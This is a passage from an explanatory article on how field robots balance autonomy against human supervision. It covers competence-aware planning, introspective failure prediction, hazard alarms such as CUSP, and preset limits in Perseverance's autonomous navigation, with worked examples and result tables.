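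They define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds. "Best level" is a clearer name, since this is not a probability of success. The best level depends on how the person perceives the robot as well as on what the robot can do, as *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) points out, so a capable robot with a nervous supervisor has a low best level.

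### A robot at an obstructed gate

Suppose a farm robot regularly reaches a gate with a branch across part of the opening. At first it may only ask for approval or let a person drive it through by remote control. The costs below come from a driving simulation in the 2022 paper. Manual control costs 10, and a request costs 2, plus 3 if the person refuses. After a refusal, the person drives the robot through for another 10. If *q* is the probability of approval, asking costs on average

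2 + (1 − *q*) × (3 + 10) = 15 − 13*q*.

Asking is therefore cheaper than manual control when *q* is above 5/13, or about 38%. The supervisor is wary at first but grows more confident:

| Requests so far | Approved so far | Approval rate | Expected cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 11.75 | Person drives |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 8.50 | Ask |
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 5.90 | Ask |
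| 40 | 34 | 85% | 3.95 | Ask |

A robot that always took the choice with the lower penalty would stop asking after four requests, and its record would stay at 25% for good. To prevent this, the system sometimes tries a neighbouring level of autonomy even when the penalty looks higher.

By the fortieth request, the supervisor has approved 20 in a row, but the recorded approval rate is only 85% because a simple tally gives early refusals the same weight as recent approvals. Supervised driving now looks even better. It carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if the person overrides, so if overrides are as common as refusals, the expected penalty is 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5. The robot asks for permission to try it.

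If the supervisor agrees and never has to override, the cost of supervised driving falls to 1. Unsupervised driving requires no help, so it has no cost unless the planning model includes the risk of failure. If a robot jammed in the gate costs 100, driving through alone is worthwhile only when the risk of jamming is below 1%, and the 34 approvals don't show whether it is.

### What the convergence result guarantees

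Basich and colleagues prove that, as feedback accumulates, the system will eventually use the best level in every situation, whatever it first assumed about the person's responses. The proof requires that:

- every combination of situation and action keeps recurring;
- the person is reasonably consistent, with fixed probabilities of giving each response;
- the robot can get from its initial levels to the best one through steps the person would approve.

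The basic version also assumes that the robot can identify its situation exactly, which it often can't do outdoors. A 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to robots that can't identify their situation with certainty.

The 2022 paper also proves that a system which starts only with levels of autonomy the person would accept will never move to one the person would reject. The robot is therefore only as safe as the person's judgement. The method assumes that the person understands what the robot can do, and that the planning model is accurate wherever the person allows the robot to act alone. Feedback corrects the robot's model of the person but not its model of the terrain. If the person wrongly trusts the robot on gravel, the system can settle on crossing gravel unsupervised without contradicting the proof.

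The experiments tested how quickly the system learns. In the first, a simulated robot delivered packages on a campus with road crossings and doors. It could see the colour of a door but had to learn from feedback which colours it was allowed to open in each building. On its first run, it asked for approval before 46% of its actions. By run 150, a person performed 12.5% of the actions and the robot did the rest unsupervised. By then it had received about 275 responses and was using the best level of autonomy in almost every situation it could still meet on that route. When the deliveries varied, it took 450 runs and about 375 responses to reach the best level in close to 100% of situations across the whole campus.

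A simulated car also learned to pass an obstacle by edging into the oncoming lane. After fewer than 60 responses, it reached the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations, and it had rarely or never seen most of the others. A real supervisor could manage that many responses, but in these tests they came from programs that behaved as the proof requires.

### Supervisors who change their minds

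Real supervisors are harder to predict. In the 2022 simulations, Basich and colleagues varied how often the simulated person responded correctly. The system still reached the best level when the person was right 80% of the time, but it needed roughly twice as many responses as when the person was right 90% or 100% of the time.

Sensible feedback can also look random. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them. If its software doesn't distinguish the two kinds of door, a person's approvals and refusals will appear arbitrary, and the robot may become needlessly dependent on help. The researchers found signs of a similar problem when they analysed two safety drivers' overrides of a real prototype car. None of the eleven features in the car's model predicted the overrides well; the strongest correlation was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the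 other, and the useful features differed between them.

Their remedy is to search the data the robot collects but doesn't use in planning. For example, drivers may take over sooner when another car is waiting behind them, so adding that feature would make their overrides more predictable. The method worked in simulation, where the missing features were always somewhere in the data. It can't help if the supervisor is reacting to something the robot never records, such as a forecast of rain.

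A supervisor can also get tired or busy, or hand over to a colleague. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) simulated a drone whose operator was sometimes occupied with other aircraft. The original method reached the best level in only 78% of situations, because it averaged over the operator's busy and free periods. A version that accounted for the operator's availability reached it in 100%. That version needs to know the operator's current state. It is easy to tell whether an operator is on another call, but much harder to tell whether they are tired.

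### Predicting failures in places never visited

A place-by-place record is empty on the first visit, and the robot may have to fail somewhere before it learns to avoid it. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, get round this by learning what trouble looks like instead of where it happened. Their method, CPIP, works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a neural network learns to recognise parts of a camera image where the robot's stereo vision misjudges distance. A depth camera supplies the true distances, so nobody has to label the images by hand.
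2. Two further networks learn which of these suspect patches tend to precede a failure. One looks at all the patches in their positions and the other at each patch separately. The software accepts a warning only if both support it.
3. In a new place, the robot uses these warnings to update its estimated risk for each stretch of the map. The planner then weighs a longer route against the chance and cost of failing on a shorter one.

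The first step matters because distance errors are common but navigation failures are rare. A network that learns to predict failures directly from whole images has few examples to learn from and may memorise the training site. Rabiee and colleagues tried such a network, and it did about as well as CPIP at its training site but much worse at a new one.

The update in step 3 uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

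new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds from the latest images − starting log-odds.

Suppose the robot starts by assuming a 1% risk on every stretch, and the images from one pass indicate a 30% risk. Its estimate rises to 30%. If the images from a second pass also indicate 30%, the estimate rises to 95%, because both readings are far above the initial 1%. This is reasonable if the two readings are independent evidence, but if the same shiny wall caused both, the second adds little and 95% is too high.

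The comparison method counted past failures on each stretch of the map. Both methods ran in places that CPIP had not seen in training:

| Test | Tasks | Completed with CPIP | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city streets | 100 | 97% | 83% |
| Real robot, indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |

In the simulation, CPIP avoided 14 failures that would have ended a task for good, such as collisions, compared with 9 for the failure counts. CPIP recognised each type of failure just over 70% of the time, and most of its errors occurred when the cause looked very different from its training examples.

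These results are good evidence that a robot can transfer experience from one building to another, but they are weaker evidence for outdoor use. The real robot encountered tiles, carpet, reflective surfaces and obstacles without visible texture, all of which can cause errors in stereo vision. In this version, the networks check only for errors in measuring distance, so they would miss other hazards, such as a soft slope that can trap a robot even when its distance measurements are correct.

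### Rare failures and old records

The real robot completed all 31 of its tasks with CPIP, but this doesn't show that its risk was close to zero. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what we can conclude from a failure-free record. A 95% confidence bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 31 tasks, the bound is about 9%. A robot that should call its supervisor when the risk exceeds 4.2%, the earlier break-even value for the cornfield, would need about 70 failure-free crossings to get the bound that low. The robot at the gate, which needs a risk below 1%, would need 299 failure-free passages, which would take almost ten months at one a day.

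The worst failures of road vehicles are extremely rare, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that showing a vehicle is safe through failure-free driving alone may therefore require an infeasible amount of testing. Other evidence can reduce that amount if it gives good grounds for confidence before the tests begin. Field robots can also pool results from similar gates or rows, but somebody has to decide which ones are similar.

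Software updates can make a long record obsolete. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Discarding the whole record after each update would waste feedback that took people effort to give. In *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, Basich (2020) suggests returning the robot to a lower level of autonomy in the situations the update affects, until it earns its permissions back. This is a sensible compromise, though Basich acknowledges that it isn't easy to determine in advance which situations an update will affect.

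The ground also changes with the seasons. For *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 km of sensor data over a year in a subarctic forest, where temperatures varied by 60 °C and more than a metre of snow built up in open areas. Snow changes a robot's height and tilt as well as the appearance of its surroundings. A robot that passed safely through a gate on every visit from June to September has no record there in deep snow, however many visits it made.

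The robot may not even be able to find the right record. Boxan and colleagues tested whether a robot could locate itself on a map made in a different season. Methods based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, succeeded, but those using cameras or radar often failed, sometimes within a single season. In *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026), a tracked robot repeated a route through a Czech forest park 178 times, and navigation with fixed maps failed even between day and night.

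This is a problem for both of Gurău and colleagues' methods. One looks up records by position using satellite signals, which trees and snow can block, and the other matches images from cameras. If the robot can't match its surroundings to a record, it should treat the place as new. Under the 60% rule with equal costs, that means a person should drive.

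## The third view: a separate alarm monitors the robot

A robot on new ground has no record to rely on, and its self-assessment may come from a faulty model. In the third view, a separate program has the sole job of warning when a drive is becoming dangerous. The robot may act alone until the alarm sounds, at which point it stops or a person takes over.

The case for a separate alarm starts with how navigation software chooses a path. A typical program generates several candidate paths, scores each for risk and follows the one with the best score, even if every candidate is dangerous. On a slope that keeps getting steeper, the software keeps choosing the least bad path, and its output may not show that the situation has changed. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) finds this gap throughout off-road navigation, where the usual methods deal with safety before the robot commits to a path but don't check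 whether continuing along it is still safe. Making the robot stop whenever even its best path scores badly works only if the score reflects the danger.

### Learning from interventions

An alarm has to learn from examples of danger. Few developers can afford to let robots roll over to provide them, but they do have logs of tests in which a person took control. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used such logs to train a small wheeled robot. The robot drove 17.4 km of suburban pavement in six hours, while a person followed with a remote control and took control 1,926 times because the robot had hit something or was leaving the pavement. A neural network learned to predict how likely the person was to take control, given the camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk. On 2.3 km of new pavement, it averaged 87.5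 m between interventions, compared with 13.4 m for a network that learned to copy the driving in the same data.

Kahn and colleagues used these predictions to steer, so their robot still needed someone walking behind it. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into an alarm called PAAD for TerraSentia, the crop-row robot. PAAD uses the camera image, a lidar scan and the planned path to predict the probability of failure at ten points along the next 1.8 m or so.

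The network receives the planned path as a line drawn in the camera's view. Earlier networks received steering commands instead, which don't reliably show where a robot will go when its wheels slip. When Ji and colleagues gave three of these earlier networks the same image with several different planned movements, the predictions hardly changed, so they depended almost entirely on the image.

The training and test data came from 4.1 km of driving in corn fields in autumn 2020, with two days kept aside for testing. PAAD scored 0.65 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that are correct. A network like that of Kahn and colleagues scored 0.54. Ji and colleagues then replayed another 1.3 km of recordings as if they were live:

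| Field | Failures needing a person | Caught by PAAD | False detections | False detections per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 750 m | 3 | 3 | 1 | about 3 |
| Weedy, 550 m | 8 | 7 | 8 | about 31 |

The last column assumes a constant speed of 0.6 m/s, the robot's reference speed in the main data set. The alarm worked well in an ordinary field, but weeds raised the false-alarm rate about tenfold.

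Leaves can cause false alarms by covering the camera and the lidar at the same moment. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (Schreiber, Ji and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, addresses this with a network that estimates whether each sensor is blocked and, if so, relies more on readings from just before. If the row was clear a moment ago, a passing leaf doesn't set off the alarm, but the predicted risk rises the longer the sensors stay blocked.

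On the same corn data, the average F1 score over five training runs rose from 0.60 for PAAD to 0.64. A measure that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. The memory fixes a real problem, but most of the remaining errors evidently have other causes.

These detectors learned one narrow task. Ji and colleagues count TerraSentia drifting through a gap into the next row as a failure, even if it hits nothing, because it has stopped doing its job. An alarm trained this way can't transfer directly to a forest or a hillside, because there are no rows there.

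### Unfamiliar ground and dangerous ground

Designers can train the alarm without examples of failure by using only examples of safe driving and having it warn about everything else. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a detector that learned only from terrain a robot had crossed safely and treated unfamiliar terrain as unsafe. Given one safe and one unsafe example from its test data, the best version would rank them correctly more than 95% of the time.

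But unfamiliar ground isn't necessarily dangerous. A firm track under its first snow may look new and be safe, while a grassy bank that looks like a hundred others may still tip the robot over if it crosses at the wrong angle. Kang and Seo make the same objection, and *SAFE* (2025), which concerns robot arms, calls it "overly restrictive" to treat every unseen situation as a failure when robots are supposed to take on new tasks. An alarm of this kind would go off most often in the places a robot was sent to explore, and might not go off on the bank.

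More recent detectors are designed to pick out only the unfamiliar things that matter. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for novelty in the features that the robot's control network extracts from its sensors. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) build the detector into the navigation network itself. They argue that an external detector has no access to how the network represents a scene, so it may miss the network's weaknesses and raise the alarm over irrelevant details.

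InFeR retrains the navigation network to compress each image into a short code that keeps the information needed to choose a movement. Training also pulls the codes towards a standard bell curve. An image unlike the training data tends to produce a code far from that curve, and the distance is the alarm score. The software then identifies which part of the image raised the score. If that part is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it backs up along its recent path. If several attempts fail, it calls for help.

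Wang and colleagues staged each type of failure 20 times on a legged robot. It responded correctly to blacked-out cameras every time, to dead ends in 95% of trials, to obstacles that suddenly appeared nearby in 85%, and to clutter it could have escaped from in 75%. When it chose its recovery moves at random, the last three figures fell to 75%, 55% and 55%, so locating the trouble clearly helps. The robot also completed a 300 m route through an indoor plaza and a park without intervention.

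Most of these failures were easy to see, such as a blocked path or a person stepping in front of the robot. InFeR learns only from successful driving, so it has no examples of ground that looks normal but isn't. Building the alarm into the navigation network also makes the alarm somewhat less independent, since a gap in the training data may affect both the alarm and the navigation.

### How CUSP learns when driving becomes unsafe

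CUSP, which Kang and Seo published in October 2026, returns to learning from interventions but targets a moment before the takeover. Someone watching a robot climb onto a bank may notice trouble but wait to see whether the robot corrects itself before taking over. A detector trained on the takeover therefore learns from driving that has already been unsafe for a while. CUSP tries to learn when a person would first judge it unsafe to continue, which Kang and Seo call the "perception onset".

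The method works as follows:

1. Three people watch the recorded video of each drive. They mark the frame just before the takeover, then rewind and mark the first frame at which continuing along the path would lead into the hazard. The median of their three times becomes the onset label.
2. A general-purpose vision network, which CUSP leaves unchanged, converts each camera image into numerical features. CUSP uses the features of the strip of ground that the robot plans to cross, how they have changed over the past one and two seconds, and the features of the whole scene. It also takes account of speed and the curve of the path, because the same bank is riskier in a fast turn.
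3. A smaller network learns to predict how soon an onset will come.
4. Twice a second, CUSP compares the resulting risk score with normal driving at that site and adds any sustained excess to a running total. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold.

Step 3 uses survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. Nobody knows how long those patients will live, but each has survived at least that long. Similarly, the network can learn from a stretch of driving without an onset, because any onset must come later. Kang and Seo had only 163 onsets to train on, but the network also learned from all 39,480 frames of normal driving.

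The network looks four seconds ahead in eight half-second steps. For each step it outputs *p*, the chance that the onset comes then, given that it hasn't come earlier. The chance of an onset at some point in the four seconds is

*s* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₈).

If each step has a 5% chance, *s* is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. That isn't a real probability, because the training gives extra weight to the rare onsets. Kang and Seo use *s* only to rank moments by risk, so a supervisor can't put it into the break-even rule for calling.

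People don't agree exactly on when driving became unsafe, so Kang and Seo give an onset more weight if the robot was already tilting unusually in the four seconds before it. The network ignored the timing of 49 of the 163 onsets because there was too little tilt before them. In the final test, this weighting raised the number of detected hazards from 45 to 85. Most of the gain came at a site where the hazards were bushes and tree trunks on level ground, where tilt should hardly matter. Kang and Seo explain that the weighting sharpened the highest scores, which pushed slow build-ups over the alarm threshold. They fixed their settings before the final test, so the settings were not tuned to its results. But other reasonable ways of weighting by tilt detected only 41 to 62 hazards, so it is hard to know how well the method would work on another robot.

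### The running sum

A single high score may come from glare or a branch in front of the camera, whereas a real hazard usually builds up over several frames. CUSP tells them apart with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that statisticians have used since the 1950s to detect lasting changes. First it expresses each risk score as *z*, the number of standard spreads above the median for normal driving at the site. Then it updates the total:

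*C* = max(0, previous *C* + *z* − *k*).

Kang and Seo set *k* to 3, so a score adds to the total only if it is more than three spreads above normal. A lower score reduces the total, which can't fall below zero.

Suppose the alarm sounds when *C* reaches 8. These are two short series of scores:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief spike, *z* | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Running sum, *C* | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
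| Steady rise, *z* | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Running sum, *C* | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9: alarm | – |

The spike adds 5 to the running sum, and that 5 then drains away. The steady rise never gets above 6, but it sets off the alarm at the fourth frame, 1.5 seconds after the first. A simple alarm that responded to any score above 7 would have sounded for the spike and missed the steady rise. On CUSP's own scores, the best threshold of this kind found 53 hazards in the final test, while the running sum found 85.

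Even with the running sum, one false spike can set off the alarm if it is large enough. With these settings, a score of 11 would be enough. Kang and Seo saw this happen when they trained the same network on takeovers instead of onsets. That version made highly confident predictions, so its occasional mistakes produced huge spikes that used up much of the permitted number of false alarms, and it detected only 34 hazards.

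The threshold can differ from 8 because CUSP sets it separately at each site, using a two-minute drive on safe ground. It aims for at most ten false alarms an hour, or one every six minutes, and a two-minute drive is too short to measure that rate. The rule effectively requires no false alarms during the drive, so a threshold that would give 20 an hour has about an even chance of passing. In the test, the actual rates nevertheless stayed between 7.3 and 12.9 an hour.

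### Results at five unseen sites

Kang and Seo tested CUSP at five sites not used in its training. They counted a takeover caused by a hazard to the robot as detected if the alarm sounded between the onset and the takeover. For comparison, they adapted nine existing methods and set each to the same target of ten false alarms an hour. PAAD tied for the best of the nine.

| Site | Driver | Events | Detected by CUSP | Missed by CUSP | Detected by PAAD |
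|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Navigation software | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| II | Navigation software | 50 | 40 | 10 | 14 |
| III | Remote operator | 28 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| IV | Remote operator | 13 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| V | Remote operator | 40 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| All | | 142 | 85 | 57 | 26 |

CUSP's lead is large, even considering that the other methods were built for different jobs. It also supports the distinction between unfamiliar and dangerous ground. WVN, the other method with 26 detections, combines predicted roughness with novelty. Sixteen of its detections came from Site II, where vegetation visibly filled the path. At the other four sites, the path often looked drivable and the danger came from slopes and banks. WVN found 10 of the 92 events at those sites, and CUSP found 45.

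CUSP still missed 57 events, or 40%. The sites included about 205 minutes of normal driving, so a supervisor who relied only on the alarm would have faced about 17 hazards without warning per hour of normal driving. Loosening the threshold wouldn't fix this, because at the three sites with a remote operator, detection levelled off at about 60% however many false alarms Kang and Seo allowed. They suspect the remaining hazards were of kinds rare in training. Some may also have been out of view, since the robot's low camera can't see a ditch behind a crest. A separate alarm can't detect such hazards if it uses the same camera as the navigation software.

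A study of forest hazards shows how hard it is to recognise a new kind of hazard from a few interventions. In *GAFT*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 40 runs in which a wheeled rover got stuck, 29 on pale fallen logs and 11 on dark, stubby pieces of wood. A label of "stuck" doesn't tell the network which part of the image was responsible. Standard ways of adapting a vision network scored between 0.83 and 0.95 out of 1 on the kind of hazard they had trained on, but less than 0.03 on the other. Xu and colleagues did better by first training the network to attend to nearby objects that stick up 5 to 50 cm from the ground, but the network still recognised only 36% of the images of the unfamiliar hazard.

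A remote operator drove the robot at three sites, which supplied 81 of the 142 events. CUSP requires a planned path, and a person with a joystick doesn't supply one, so Kang and Seo reconstructed it from where the robot went next. That information would not be available to an alarm at the time. The comparison with PAAD remains fair because PAAD received the same information, but the absolute detection rate is less certain. A person driving a robot also gets into different kinds of trouble than navigation software does. The two autonomous sites are more realistic. CUSP found 44 of 61 events there, with 40 of 50 at Site II but only 4 of 11 at Site I.

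### Labels made with hindsight

The people who labelled the onsets knew that each drive had ended in a takeover. Knowing how something ends makes the signs look clearer than they were. In *We Saw It All Along*, Bernstein, Atance and colleagues (2004) showed children and adults blurred pictures of common objects that gradually sharpened. Those who already knew what the object was overestimated how early someone else would recognise it. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* describes the general tendency as robust and difficult to correct.

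Taking the median of three labels limits the influence of one careless annotator, but it doesn't correct an error that all three share. If the labeled onsets are too early, the period in which an alarm counts as a detection is too long, and every method in the test looks better than it should. The network may also learn to warn before a person at the scene would have seen anything wrong.

Early labels may still make good training data. Detections fell from 85 to 72 when Kang and Seo extended the label to include the second after the onset, and to 58 when they extended it to the takeover. This suggests that the start of a hazard is the right thing to learn, but it can't show that the labels match what people notice at the time, because the test used labels made in the same way. A fairer check would be to show people complete drives, some with a takeover and some without, and have them press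 a button when they become worried.

That check might also change the count of false alarms. Kang and Seo labelled onsets only where a takeover followed. If the robot nearly tipped over but recovered by itself, the recording counts as normal driving and an alarm there counts as false, though many supervisors would have wanted it.

### Ten robots and one supervisor

Ten false alarms an hour may be acceptable for someone already watching one robot, but a supervisor of ten robots would get 100 an hour, or one every 36 seconds, in addition to the genuine ones. For chemical plants and similar sites, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends about one alarm per operator every ten minutes and rates more than two as poor. The supervisor would get about 17 false alarms in that time. The guidance allows ten minutes to understand a problem, correct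 it and see the result, and advises other industries to adjust the figures. Someone who only has to glance at a video could handle more alarms. But if each one took 5 minutes, as in the earlier cornfield example, one robot's false alarms would take up 50 minutes of every hour.

The test also makes the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary work. Its false-alarm rates imply 32 false alarms, so 85 of 117 alarms, or 73%, were genuine. But the robot was meeting about 42 hazards for every hour of normal driving, far more than any operator would tolerate on a working farm. If a robot met one hazard an hour, and CUSP still detected 60% of hazards with the same false-alarm rates, only about one alarm in 18 would be genuine. That share would fall further if the robot drove better and met fewer hazards.

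CUSP detects fewer events when it is set to raise fewer false alarms. At the sites with a remote operator, it detected 51% of events when the target was ten false alarms an hour, but only about 30% when it was six. With ten robots, meeting the chemical-plant target would limit each to 0.6 false alarms an hour.

CUSP's warnings were also short, coming more than two seconds before the takeover in only 64 of the 142 events. Two seconds may be enough for a person already holding the joystick, but not for one who first has to find out which of ten robots is in trouble. A slow robot could easily stop itself in that time. If it paused for ten seconds after each false alarm, it would lose less than 3% of its working time, and it could use the pause to look again, back up or choose another route, much as InFeR does, before calling anyone. For the supervisor to receive no more than six false alarms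 an hour, the ten robots would have to resolve 94% of them on their own. CUSP only detects hazards, and Kang and Seo leave the robot's response to future work.

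## The fourth view: limits set in advance by operators, as on Mars rovers

If a robot on Mars sent a warning to its supervisor on Earth two seconds before trouble, the warning would arrive minutes too late. In the fourth view, people do most of their supervising before the robot sets off. They decide how far it may tilt and where it may not go. The robot then drives alone until it reaches one of these limits, where it stops and waits for instructions.

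The break-even rule shows why preset limits suit Mars. Suppose that Perseverance loses one day by stopping early, and that getting stuck would end a mission with 800 days left. (The mission's current extension runs to about the end of 2028, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).) The rover should stop whenever its risk of getting stuck is above 1 in 800, or about 0.1%. Operators can't confirm a risk that small from the rover's record, because that would take about 2,400 failure-free drives, and Perseverance hasn't been on Mars for that many days.

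Engineers can set a limit without estimating the risk of each drive. They can test a copy of the rover on steep sand on Earth and choose a maximum tilt based on the results. Their colleagues can read the limit, dispute it and test whether the software enforces it, which is much harder to do with a risk score from a neural network. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) adds that rules based on the shape of the ground suit places where training data is scarce.

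### How Perseverance drives

The engineers who prepare the drives, called rover planners, start from images taken in orbit. They choose the waypoints and mark keep-in zones, which the rover must not leave, and keep-out zones, which it must not enter. Between waypoints the rover steers itself with a system called AutoNav. The current version of its path-choosing software is Enhanced Navigation, or ENav, which works roughly like this:

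1. The cameras photograph the ground in stereo while the rover is moving, and the software turns the images into a height map.
2. ENav lists possible paths up to 15 m ahead and ranks them, taking account of the zones and of how well each path leads towards the goal.
3. Starting at the top of the list, a program called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE) calculates the highest and lowest position that each wheel could take on that ground. It then judges the path by the worst case.
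4. The rover follows a path that passes and repeats the process as it goes. If no path passes, it stops.

In a simplified example of step 3, two wheels are 2 m apart. The height map puts the left wheel between 20 and 60 cm above a reference level, and the right wheel between 0 and 10 cm. The middle of each range gives a tilt of about 10°. In the worst case, the left wheel is at 60 cm and the right wheel at 0, for a tilt of about 17°. Under a 16° limit, a planner that used the middle values would accept the path, but one that used the worst case would reject it. A less precise height map therefore makes the rover more cautious, without anyone having to convert the uncertainty into a probability.

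If the first few paths fail, ACE has to check more of the list, which is slow. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) tried to rank safe paths earlier. According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), simulated trials of this approach reduced computing time without making ACE worse at detecting unsuitable ground. This division of labour is sensible because, as long as every path still has to pass the fixed check, a poor ranking only wastes time.

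The mission doesn't treat a stop as a failure. Verma, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* that the rover's logs record a "fault" whenever something interrupts a drive. Most "no path" faults are normal and mean that the rover avoided an obstacle nobody knew about. Every AutoNav drive should end with a different fault, when the time allowed for driving runs out.

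### What counts as autonomous driving

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed the rover Opportunity's distance record of 45.16 km. According to JPL, AutoNav evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of this distance, compared with about 5% for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover, assessed the path ahead using 20 measurement points, while Perseverance processes 600,000 each time it looks.

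The breakdown that Verma and colleagues give for September 2024 shows what the 90% includes besides the driving in which the rover steers round obstacles:

| What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Maps the ground and steers round hazards | 75% |
| Maps the ground and stops at hazards | Under 1% |
| Maps the ground but follows the path sent from Earth regardless | 15% |
| Follows the path sent from Earth without mapping | 9% |

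The 90% figure combines the first three rows. In the third row, people chose the path and the rover did not use its own map, so 75% is the better figure to compare with a field robot that chooses its own path.

Even 75% is far more than earlier rovers managed, and the main reason is speed. Older versions of AutoNav typically covered only tens of metres a day. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can plan while driving. By December 2025 it had averaged 93 m an hour when steering round obstacles and 82 m an hour when following a path from Earth, according to Maimone and colleagues. Letting the rover find its own way therefore no longer slows it down. On its longest day, in June 2025, it drove 411.7 m, 98% of it in the obstacle-avoiding mode. The furthest any earlier rover had driven in a day was 219 m.

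### Stopping because of doubt about position

Keep-out zones work only if the rover knows where it is on the map. It has no satellite positioning, and small errors in its image-based tracking add up. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive of 655.8 m over three Martian days in which uncertainty about the rover's position grew from zero to 32.92 m. This uncertainty can reach about 35 m, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

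The software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones as the uncertainty grows. Suppose the planned route passes between two keep-out zones 20 m apart, and the uncertainty grows by about 5 cm for every metre driven, as it did on that three-day drive. If each zone expands by the full uncertainty, the gap narrows to 10 m after 100 m of driving and closes after 200 m. The rover then stops, even though the real gap is still 20 m wide and the rover may be heading for the middle of it.

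Before 2026, only people could correct the rover's estimate of its position. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, where mapping experts matched it to orbital images and sent back the true position, which could take a day or more. Vandi Verma, who leads robotics engineering for the mission, sums up their usual message as "You’re not lost, you’re safe. Keep going." By September 2023, the farthest the rover had driven without such a review was 699.9 m, over three days.

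Information can clearly reduce this uncertainty. The rover had cameras and could carry an orbital map, but it lacked a way to match the two on board.

### Mars Global Localization

JPL's engineers found the computing power in an unlikely place. Perseverance carries a base station that it once used to talk to Ingenuity, a small helicopter that no longer flies. The base station contains a commercial smartphone processor, much faster than the rover's main computers. Mars Global Localization uses it as follows:

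1. The rover stops and takes five pairs of stereo images of its surroundings.
2. The software combines them into a single view from above.
3. It searches a stored orbital map for the matching patch of ground. The matching builds on the census transform, which records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours and so depends less on the overall lighting.
4. The rover adopts the new position, with its smaller uncertainty, and can continue along the planned route.

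The calculation takes about two minutes and gives the position to within about 25 cm. In the example above, that uncertainty would leave 19.5 m of the 20 m gap open.

The team tested the method on data from 264 of the rover's earlier stops, and JPL reports that it found the right position every time. Verma and colleagues had found that its position estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 0.5 m on average, with no outliers.

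The processor was harder to trust than the method because it has no protection against radiation. In testing, identical runs gave positions that differed by about a millimetre, which the engineers traced to damaged bits in the memory. Their software now avoids the known damaged bits. It also repeats the calculation, and one of the main computers accepts an answer only if two runs agree. At first the runs had to agree exactly, but the team later allowed a difference of about 10 cm in case new damage appeared. This tolerance is still smaller than the method's own error.

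The check was useful on the first day, 2 February 2026. After a 159 m drive, the first run failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical answers, and the rover accepted them. When the check was used again on 16 February, it needed only two runs.

Agreement between runs is good evidence that the memory worked, but it can't reveal a false match. If the software confused one patch of ground with another that looked similar, every run would probably give the same wrong answer. That would be worse than no answer, because the rover would shrink its safety margins around the wrong position. The evidence against such mistakes is a perfect score on 264 earlier stops, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. The method also works only where the rover has a map on board, and the first map covered roughly a square kilometre.

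The rover can make these longer drives because it has a better estimate of its own position, which is a form of self-assessment within fixed limits. Nobody had to redraw a keep-out zone or relax the wheel check. The enlarged zones do shrink, but only back towards the lines the planners drew. JPL calls the distance the rover can now cover without contacting Earth "potentially unlimited", though the gain is mainly in drives that last several days. In October 2026 the record for a single day was still the one from June 2025, and glare still forced the rover to park by mid-afternoon when driving towards the Sun.

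### Too strict on slopes, too weak on sand

Other limits did have to change. When Perseverance landed, ENav could not choose paths tilted by more than 16°. Engineers had taken this number from the worst performance of a test copy of Curiosity, an earlier rover, on pure sand. The limit was strict but caused little trouble for three years because the crater floor is fairly flat. Then, from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover was on ground so steep or rocky that AutoNav could find no path, and planners had to direct every drive themselves.

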